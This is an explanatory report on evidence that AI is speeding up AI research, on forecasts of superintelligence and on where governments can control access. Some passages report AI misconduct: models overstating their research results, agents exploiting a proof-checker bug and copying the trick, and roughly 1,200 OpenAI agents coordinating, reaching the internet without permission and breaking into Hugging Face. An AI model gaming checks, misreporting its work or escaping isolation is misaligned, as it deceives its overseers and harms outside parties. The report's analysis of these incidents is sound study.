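The assumption about quality is the weak point. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions. Even if coding took no time, they could complete only twice as many projects and produce only twice as much code. An eightfold rise in code would then have to come from more code per project, and the extra code may be worth little. One reader who responded to Kwa's note described something similar in product work, where easier coding let people test more ideas, but they found good ones about as often as before.

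Counting lines of code can also understate what AI contributes. An agent that finds out why a large training run keeps crashing might save a team a week by changing one line.

Estimates of hours saved have similar problems. People give AI extra tasks that it does quickly but that they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher who asks for ten charts when one would have been enough may report saving a lot of time on the other nine. Measures of speed can also miss cases where AI lets someone do more valuable work. In a survey of AI use in May, METR (2026) therefore asked separately about speed, meaning how long tasks take, and value, meaning what a worker's team or managers would find valuable.

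People also find it hard to estimate how much AI helps them. In METR's early 2025 experiment with software developers, tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). In a follow-up the next February, METR (2026) thought developers were probably faster with AI by then, but called its new data only very weak evidence. It had cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part, and it could not reliably time developers who ran several agents at once.

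Anthropic used a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report to support the claim that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion but thought the survey provided little evidence for it. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests surveying employees who understand exactly what the different kinds of speed-up mean, even if they are not a representative sample. That seems sensible, because an employee who reports being "four times as productive" might mean coding speed, tasks completed or useful research, and only the last is very informative about recursive self-improvement.

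### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Progress in the models is a more direct measure because it reflects bottlenecks that counts of code leave out. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) starts from this measure and then examines how much of the change came from AI.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training computation, headcount and AI use. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR calling this access unprecedented. However, METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models, according to Lorica's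 *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly for analysing data. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also disclosed that criticising a company's redactions could affect METR's future access to companies.

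The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Estimate | Recent progress as a multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from Anthropic's index | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
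| Other reasonable ways of analysing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement for Anthropic | about 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The main estimate implies that Anthropic made about two years of progress, at the old pace, in one year. Including recent internal models, which the public cannot use, raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 times the old pace. Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at public models could argue that there was one jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace.

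The lower figure for all developers is harder to explain. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. If the earlier figures were too low, part of the measured speed-up would come from that error. Anthropic's models also now score close to the maximum on more and more of the tests, and an index could miss real gains once the tests become too easy. The tests consist mostly of well-specified tasks with clear answers, and METR is uncertain how closely such scores track ability in messier real work. An index could therefore rise quickly while models improved much less at choosing research projects.

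METR's best guess is that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, though it calls that figure substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, but it thinks other factors probably influenced the first part of the acceleration, in late 2025. The acceleration METR found came from people working with AI, since AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although researchers reported "signs of life".

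Outsiders can check the test scores much better than they can check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. It told METR that this was to avoid helping other developers move faster. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, some key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but the public cannot see the analysis behind that finding either. METR writes that readers have to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. Its willingness to publish unwelcome findings about Anthropic makes that judgement easier to trust, but outsiders cannot repeat the work.

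### How much faster the researchers must have become

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concludes from METR's public findings that doubling the rate of progress takes far more than doubling researchers' output. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

If training computation keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve more than twice as fast to double overall progress. Cotra puts the figure at 2.5 to 3 times. It is 2.5 if methods supplied two thirds of the earlier progress, and 3 if they supplied half. She widens the range to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and its causes.

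Cotra also assumes that research labour and the computation for experiments matter equally in finding better methods. Labour must then rise by the square of the desired speed-up, so a speed-up of 2 to 3 times requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so she estimates that AI must by now be multiplying labour by about 10. Anthropic's staff informally report a multiple of about 12.

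The agreement between these numbers is weaker confirmation than it looks, because it depends on how much labour matters relative to experiments, which no one has measured well. If labour mattered only half as much as experiments, a threefold speed-up in methods would require 27 times the labour instead of nine. The staff figure is also a self-report, with the usual weaknesses. Still, the calculation shows how researchers could honestly report an enormous change in their work while the models improve only about twice as fast. It does not show whether the acceleration can sustain itself.

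### A steady trend at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind looked for the same effect in its own work and reported in October that it had not found a significant one. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reported that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but the company's internal index of capabilities had kept rising at a steady rate. The Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more computation and organisational investment.

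About 88% of Anthropic's code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. This is consistent with Anthropic's figure that AI wrote more than 90% of its code, because an AI system can write every line of a change that a person had to correct twice. The 90% figure measures who wrote the code, so the two numbers don't show that Anthropic's engineers had less to do.

A steady rate of progress also does not rule out a contribution from AI. If new ideas were getting harder to find, progress would have slowed without more research labour, and AI may have supplied that labour. DeepMind's finding is still evidence against a general doubling across the leading companies, unless DeepMind's index is much less sensitive than Anthropic's.

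In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026). He used the term in its wide sense and was not claiming that AI could do the job alone. His remark and the October report could both be right, because the situation may have changed since October, or AI may have helped a great deal without raising the rate of progress above its old trend. His remark carries less weight than the October report because he gave no measurement, but it makes that report a less reliable guide to DeepMind's position in December.

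### Tests of original research

Companies' figures mostly describe AI and people working together. To learn what AI systems can discover by themselves, researchers have to give them an open question and let them work on it without human help.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently found. Two of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had not seen the human method. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, they achieved 15% and 2% of its gain, respectively, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They already knew of the human method, so their results are poor evidence of models' ability to invent such methods.

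This kind of test is severe because the models had to match a success that Epoch AI picked afterwards, while human researchers only had to find some good method. It would be fairer to also count how often human teams with the same budget found anything comparable. But the low scores do show that a model can write fluent code and run a long series of experiments without producing a new idea.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions that people had worked on but not yet published, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents did all of the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on the questions rejected both results. Two questions are a very small sample, and people who have spent months on a problem may be demanding judges. Even so, the combination of competent engineering and unsatisfactory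 research matches OpenAI's finding that agents do little of the planning, and METR's finding about fully autonomous contributions.

AI could still be speeding up research at Anthropic despite these failures. If people supply the ideas and agents run the experiments in a tenth of the time, progress can accelerate a lot without any AI system inventing a training method. The overstated write-ups give more reason to doubt the measurements, because a company that asks its models to rate AI's share of research is relying on similar systems to judge that research soundly.

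### What it meant to meet Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, contains a threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI progress due to AI. In Cotra's summary of the July 2026 version, the threshold has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall capabilities to be improving at twice their fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI automating the research, rather than faster growth in computation or other inputs.

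In August, Anthropic's public risk report put the company below that level. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that AI had made the company's research significantly faster, but that the company did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI. Anthropic was less certain in the private version, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Its central estimate was a speedup of just under two times, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

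METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low. But the review finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold that Anthropic treats as an early warning.

In early November, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it amended the filing to say that it had met it. Anthropic explained there that it based this decision on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The policy counts an expected doubling as well as an observed one, so Anthropic could meet the threshold without saying that Claude had already doubled the speed of the company's research.

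Cotra thinks METR's evidence shows that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by observation. That reading is reasonable, but METR's measure differs a little from the threshold. METR compared progress on well-specified tasks with the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025, while the threshold compares progress in overall capabilities with the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. Neither version requires AI to do research without people, or the acceleration to sustain itself.

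### Data that outsiders lack

Chan, Padarath and colleagues argue in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that scores on capability tests may not reflect how far companies have automated their research, or the effects of that automation. They recommend that companies and independent organisations track other things, including the share of research spending that goes to computation rather than people, how researchers divide their time, and incidents in which AI systems subvert the research they are working on.

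Companies are starting to publish some of this information. OpenAI's November report has data on the cost of agents relative to human labour and on where researchers spend their time. But each company still chooses its own measures and publication dates. Without a common index, outsiders cannot tell how much of the difference between Anthropic's doubling and DeepMind's steady trend is real. They also lack regular figures for how much research labour AI adds, excluding work nobody needed, and for how progress would change if a company's computation stopped growing. Those two figures would be more useful than another count of code for measuring the strength of the self-improvement loop.

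Chan, Padarath and colleagues also want to know whether automation speeds up capabilities work more than safety work, and whether people can still oversee research as it accelerates. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computation between capabilities and safety. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped that check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion.

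## Would self-improvement lead to superintelligence, and how soon?

Self-improvement would lead to superintelligence only if AI that got better at AI research also got much better at other kinds of work. Such gains seem likely in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. They are less certain in medicine, where feedback is slow and expensive, or in politics, where people may never agree on the right answer. Some forecasters nevertheless expect AI to match or outdo the best human experts in every field by 2030.

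Genewein and colleagues say a superintelligence should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who had ten years to work on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and should take perhaps a tenth of the time. They set a much lower standard for "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which need only match the median person on most cognitive tasks. Since AI already exceeds that level in many areas, they expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks.

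### How AI could get from human level to superintelligence

AI systems can improve the code, design and chips of their successors. AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system in which a language model writes programs and tests them, has already found faster ways to multiply matrices, the operation that takes up most of a model's computation. Genewein and colleagues compare this kind of improvement to genetic evolution, with the difference that AI systems can quickly change their own blueprint, which people have never been able to do.

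AI systems can also produce training data for their successors. A developer trains each new model on the best of the previous model's answers, and the new model can then produce better ones. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess and Go in this way by playing against itself, with no change to its design. Selecting the best answers matters because a model trained on its own unfiltered output tends to stop improving or get worse.

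Groups of agents could improve by having their members specialise. If specialists need fewer resources for the same job, the group can use what is left over for more agents and narrower specialities. Genewein and colleagues point out that Einstein could not have derived general relativity while farming or hunting for his food, no matter what books he owned. They are unsure how much specialisation will matter for AI, since today's groups of agents gain mostly from working in parallel.

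Running many copies of a model might be enough to reach superintelligence even if individual models stopped improving at about human level. If effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year, a company that can run a thousand human-level agents could run a million three years later, and it could copy each one along with everything it had learned. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to argue that millions of such agents, each working much faster than a person, would fall short of superintelligence. But how much the extra agents help depends on the problem. A million agents can search a huge body of code for errors, but they may not be much better than a hundred at coming up with one very good idea.

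### Fields where a computer can check the answer

All these routes require a way to tell good results from bad ones. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem and consider it one of the most plausible practical barriers to self-improvement. Evaluation gets harder as AI surpasses people, because people can no longer judge its answers by comparing them with their own.

Automatic checkers can also fail. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and many others soon copied the trick. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and finally staged a boycott, but they had no way to stop the cheating. If a company had trained its next model on those false proofs, the model would have become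 worse while its scores went up.

Cunningham and colleagues include a related worry in their economic model, which separates narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which matter for the rest of the economy. Because the self-improvement loop needs only the narrow ones, gains in algorithmic efficiency could accelerate without AI improving any faster at most other work.

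Broad capabilities accelerate as well only if the feedback loops are strong enough to offset any decline in the benefit from better algorithms. Suppose the loops have a total strength of 1.2, and a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency at first improves broad capabilities by 1%, but this benefit shrinks by 0.3% of its size with each further 1% rise. The total for broad capabilities is then 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, which is below the threshold of 1 needed for acceleration. Once efficiency had risen a hundredfold, it would be growing about 2.5 times as fast as at the start, but broad capabilities would be growing more than a third more slowly than at the start.

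Cunningham and colleagues' best guess is that the benefit has not been shrinking, because scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen steadily with computation over many orders of magnitude. But that index combines tests that someone can score, so it is better evidence about narrow capabilities than broad ones. They think an acceleration in narrow capabilities is more likely in the near term. It could still spread to broader capabilities, for example if a system built to do well on benchmarks discovered how to learn from far fewer examples while in use. It would then need much less data in the fields where data is scarce.

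### What the mathematical results show

Mathematics shows how far AI can get when a computer can check its answers. In 2026 AI systems proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum speed-ups. They also proved that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. In October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, October 2026). About 45% of the manuscripts came with proofs that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026).

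These results make it hard to argue that AI can only repeat what people have already worked out. They also show how much a checker helps. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) says OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model therefore made reported progress on fewer than one in ten. That is a remarkable result in mathematics, where a checker can reject a failed proof with almost no effort. A model that gave sound legal advice one time in ten would be useless unless a lawyer could quickly tell which advice was sound.

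But the results do not show that the gains will spread to fields without a checker. They are what one would expect if only narrow capabilities were accelerating, since Cunningham and colleagues name mathematics as one of the fields that would benefit then. They also provide little evidence about whether AI can choose good questions, because the model was given its problems.

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that AI will change AI research as it has changed mathematics. The comparison works well for research that can be clearly scored, but less well for judging whether a new model design will still be good at a hundred times the size. Cunningham and colleagues report similarly uneven results from the companies' own tests, in which models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem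 but solved few of the complex debugging problems. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel accepts that models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities.

### Slow experiments and new concepts

If AI needs feedback from laboratory experiments to keep improving, it can improve only as fast as those experiments run, because cell growth and chemical reactions take time.

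Genewein and colleagues discuss a deeper version of this worry, which they call the abstraction barrier. Today's models learn from text that already contains the concepts people use to describe the world, such as force and cause. Perhaps they can recombine these concepts but cannot form new ones from raw observation. Genewein and colleagues think it very unlikely that a modern model could reason its way to general relativity if it had learned from just as much text, all of it written before Newton.

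Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis has proposed a similar test. According to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'*, his "Einstein Test" is to train an AI only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Passing it would be strong evidence against the abstraction barrier. The mathematical results are weaker evidence, because a model can prove a famous conjecture using concepts that mathematicians already have.

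AI could reduce the delay from slow experiments by choosing better ones, or by simulating them where simulations are accurate enough. It could also become superhuman at programming, mathematics and planning without waiting for laboratory results. Slow experiments are therefore a good reason to doubt that an intelligence explosion would cure most diseases within a year, but a weaker reason to doubt that AI could far exceed people at most cognitive work.

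### Does intelligence depend on its surroundings?

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017) that a brain or a program cannot increase its intelligence on its own. In his view, what a person can do depends on a body, an upbringing and above all a civilisation, which supplies language, tools and centuries of knowledge. A better brain in the same surroundings would therefore soon be limited by those surroundings. Chollet also described science as an existing self-improving system, and argued that it has advanced at a roughly steady pace even though the resources going into it have grown enormously.

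This is a good argument against a lone program that rewrites itself into a superintelligence. It is weaker against a company that runs many agents with access to the internet, software tools and earlier agents' work, because those agents improve their surroundings as well as themselves. Genewein and colleagues' data route works much like human culture, in that each generation of AI leaves papers, tools and worked solutions for the next. Chollet's point about science is harder to answer, because it is essentially the claim that ideas get harder to find.

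### Slow adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did. After a method is invented, companies still have to build products with it, and people, organisations and laws have to adapt, all of which happens slowly.

There is good evidence that adoption is slow. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten reported that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three. Falling costs may speed up adoption. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of computation for a fixed AI task falls by at least a factor of four each year, so work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000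 in six years.

However, only the company that builds the model has to adopt it for the self-improvement loop to run. Slow adoption elsewhere would limit AI's economic effects much more than its capabilities. A company could have a superintelligent research staff while national productivity barely moved, so a government that watched only the economy might notice the change very late.

### What researchers believe

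*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews in August and September 2025 with 25 of the 182 researchers invited. Eleven worked or had worked at frontier AI companies, and nine were in academia. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 expressed technical doubts about explosive growth.

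Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through gradual improvement, while academics more often expected to need a conceptual breakthrough. Company researchers said they had seen earlier objections proved wrong. Sceptics replied that companies depend on investors and so have a reason to exaggerate. Academics face pressures too, and one PhD student said that raising the subject at a university could make someone look like a crackpot.

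Fifteen participants distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and many of them expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the real difficulty was the evaluation problem of telling good ideas from bad ones. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear view on access, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected a public release.

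These numbers do not represent AI researchers in general. Field and colleagues looked for people who had published on related subjects or attended workshops about them, and found ten of the 25 through personal contacts and recommendations. People who think the subject is silly were probably less likely to agree to an interview. The interviews also took place before most of the evidence from 2026. The participants' reasons are therefore more useful than the totals.

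### Forecasts of different things

Forecasts from late 2026 are further apart than they look, because they refer to different levels of AI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts a "superhuman AI researcher". *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Shane Legg, another co-founder of DeepMind, predicts "Minimal AGI", according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). The researcher Ege Erdil's forecast, reported in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), is more sceptical.

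| Forecaster | What the forecast is about | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI researchers that can replace the best human ones | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Shane Legg | Minimal AGI | About 65% before 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years of October 2026 |
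| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, possibly in 2027 |
| Ege Erdil | An intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |

Legg's 65% forecast seems to be for a far less capable AI than the AI Futures Project's is, so it doesn't necessarily support the upper end of that project's range. *From AGI to ASI*, which he co-wrote, puts AGI at about the level of the median person. Someone could accept his forecast and still expect superintelligence to take decades.

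The AI Futures Project's forecast depends heavily on one company. The group infers from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI is speeding up progress there by a factor of about 1.7. That would be five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the scenario the group published in 2025. Before METR's report, even Daniel Kokotajlo, the member who expected the fastest progress, gave only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

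Looking at one company is reasonable because the first superhuman AI researcher has to appear somewhere. But the company with the largest measured speed-up may also have the largest measurement error. There would be much less reason to bring the forecast forward if the true speed-up were at the low end of METR's range, or if the result were like Google DeepMind's.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the group's scenario, a figure they later revised to 75%. But in April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of coding earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Forecasters should update on new evidence, but plans should not depend on a single date when one report can move it by a year or more.

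Hassabis gave his forecast two weeks before METR's assessment came out, so it does not rest on that assessment. Hunt (2026) reports in *Demis Hassabis cuts AGI timeline to two to three years* that he had previously said three to five years. Legg and Erdil gave their forecasts after the assessment came out and may have taken it into account. Patel cites both the assessment and the progress in mathematics. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, describes many other people revising their forecasts because of the assessment. Since many of the November forecasters were reacting to the same assessment, their agreement is weaker evidence than their number suggests.

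Past forecasts are a reason not to dismiss the early dates. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, had underestimated progress by a lot, and AI experts had also underestimated it. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. But these predictions covered only a year or two of AI progress, so they can't show who is right about whether narrow gains will spread.

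Lifland and colleagues also assume in their forecasts that nobody will deliberately slow AI down by much. So does the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who in Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026) gives a one in three chance of superintelligence that could overthrow the government within a year. Genewein and colleagues list deliberate slowdown among the possible bottlenecks, though they think economic and military competition might override it. If a government restricted chips or a company's use of its own models, the early dates could be wrong even if the forecasters had judged the technology correctly.

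## Where can a government control access, and would the controls hold?

A government can control access to powerful AI through the chips, large training runs, the model's weights, the developer's own use of the model, its release, or the individual user. US law is strongest where something or someone foreign is involved and weakest where an American company uses its own model on its own chips, which is where a self-improvement loop would run. All of these controls let some access through, but that matters less if a government only wants to delay access by some months than if it wants to prevent it.

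| Point of control | What a government could do | Main US legal power | Main limit of that power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | License sales and remote use | Export law | Does not cover American companies' chips at home |
| Training runs | Require reports or approval | Defense Production Act | Supports reports, but no clear power to forbid a run |
| Weights | Restrict transfers, punish theft | Export, trade secret and hacking law | Nobody can call back a copy |
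| Developer's own use | Require audits or waiting periods | State laws in California and New York | Companies report mostly in summaries |
| Release | Test and approve models first | No general licensing law | Free speech, and no effect on internal use |
| Users | Exclude countries or nationalities | Export law | Nationality is hard to check online |

### Chips, bought or rented

Chips are the easiest of these to control, because only a few companies can make the best ones and nobody can copy them like a file. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can require licences for exports that threaten national security or foreign policy. Its chip rules also cover many chips made abroad with American technology. Since October 2022 it has restricted China's access to the best AI chips, though not consistently. In *Revision to License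 Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the bureau stopped presuming it would refuse sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China and began deciding case by case.

Sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries have been a serious gap in the controls. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to sell advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, including its subsidiaries elsewhere. In May 2025 the bureau announced that it would not enforce a newer set of rules, which left it unclear whether the older requirement still applied. A year later the bureau had to remind exporters that it did, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig explains. Tom's Hardware reported a claim that Chinese-owned subsidiaries had bought hundreds of thousands of advanced chips.

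A company that cannot buy chips can also rent time on them in another country. The bureau has long treated renting out computing power as a service and not an export, so its rule of 19 November 2026 applies to the chips instead. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. A data centre that starts serving such customers later also needs a licence, and one that already serves them has until 17 February 2027 to get one.

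The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), calls AI "super intelligence" throughout because an executive order told agencies to use that term. It therefore covers ordinary AI chips, though it exempts systems that recommend products or posts. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion, unless the buyer is an American company and the seller reports the transaction.

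"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed that accounts for the precision of the calculations. That is about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which came out in 2022. Running at 40% of their peak speed, these chips would need about ten years to perform 10^26 operations, a threshold that several American rules have used for training runs. But they could repeat the main training run of DeepSeek-V3, a strong Chinese model from 2024, in about five months. The limit therefore rules out the largest training runs but allows useful smaller ones.

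Data centres that share work as a single system count together towards the limit, so a customer cannot avoid it by spreading one job across linked buildings. Separate rentals from unconnected providers would be harder to spot. The rule also depends on what the exporter knows, which gives a Chinese customer a reason to hide its identity by using a shell company. The bureau expects data centres to investigate who owns their customers, and threatens penalties against countries that tolerate evasion.

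Export controls on chips can slow foreign competitors, but even perfect enforcement would not slow self-improvement at the American companies that lead it. Export law does not let the government limit how many chips Anthropic or OpenAI installs in Texas or control what they train on them.

### Counting the computation in a training run

Within the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to make companies tell the government about training runs of more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The act lets the government collect information about industry but doesn't clearly let it forbid a training run, so a licensing system would need a new law.

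Regulators like to count operations because a company knows the number before training starts but learns what the model can do only afterwards. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, also sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. But Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26, including some that advanced the frontier. In *backslashN's Shortform*, the LessWrong user backslashN (2026) cites a clarification that the count includes the later stages of training. Another user replied that the largest models, such as Claude Mythos 5, may still have exceeded 10^26, since Kaplan's statement covers only most of the year's releases.

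Rising algorithmic efficiency makes this problem worse. If efficiency triples annually, a capability that took 10^26 operations in the autumn of 2023 would take about 4 × 10^24 three years later. A government would have to cut its threshold by two thirds each year to keep covering equally capable models, and each cut would require it to supervise more organisations. backslashN worries that this undermines plans for international limits, which assume that anyone training a dangerous model will need a cluster large enough to monitor.

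Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Companies would agree not to train models below a given loss until they could understand and monitor them well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea but saw drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems, so a company could respect the limit and still make its model much better at AI research.

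Chan and colleagues propose applying the strictest requirements to companies whose systems are at the frontier of AI research ability or exceed a set level of it. This test is more direct and fits the danger better than counting operations, but someone would have to measure that ability before and during internal use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* notes that there is no consensus on which signals should trigger closer monitoring or a pause.

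### Stolen weights, copied answers and open models

At one byte per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. American companies can treat weights as trade secrets, so the law can punish someone who steals them, but convicting the thief does not recover the copy. A government can also pay for better security, require it in its contracts or make it a condition of access to chips.

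The United States briefly had an export category for model weights. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, covered unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, wrote that countries and companies that accepted security conditions would get the most advanced American models and large clusters of chips. The government never enforced the rule. The remote-access rule of November 2026 tightened control of chips but formally removed the category for weights, which was the only export category written for models.

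An AI system could also steal model weights. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI gave about 1,200 internal agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They did not steal OpenAI's weights, but the incident shows that a company may need to restrain its models as well as its staff to keep its weights secure. Chan and colleagues suggest running some automated research on networks with no outside connection.

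Competitors can also copy some of a model's abilities without its weights by training their own model on its answers, which is called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Distillation does not reproduce the original model exactly, and nobody outside these companies knows how much it helped them. Still, customer access, the outermost layer, can leak some of what the developer protects by withholding the weights.

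Open-weight models limit how long a restriction can matter. In Epoch AI's *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's earlier estimate was three months and about 7 points. The lag varies by test, and was about seven months on Epoch AI's test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

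In June, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reported that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, scored 51 on another index, 3.4 months after a closed model first reached that level. By then the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The 3.4-month figure can mislead on its own because it does not predict when an open model will reach 60. By August, *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judged that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's revenue.

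A government that restricts one closed model can expect to keep its abilities scarce for perhaps four months to a year, unless it also controls open models. It has little power to do that, because American export rules mostly don't restrict published software and several of the best open models come from China. A few months can still be useful, for example to repair software before attackers get a model that finds its flaws.

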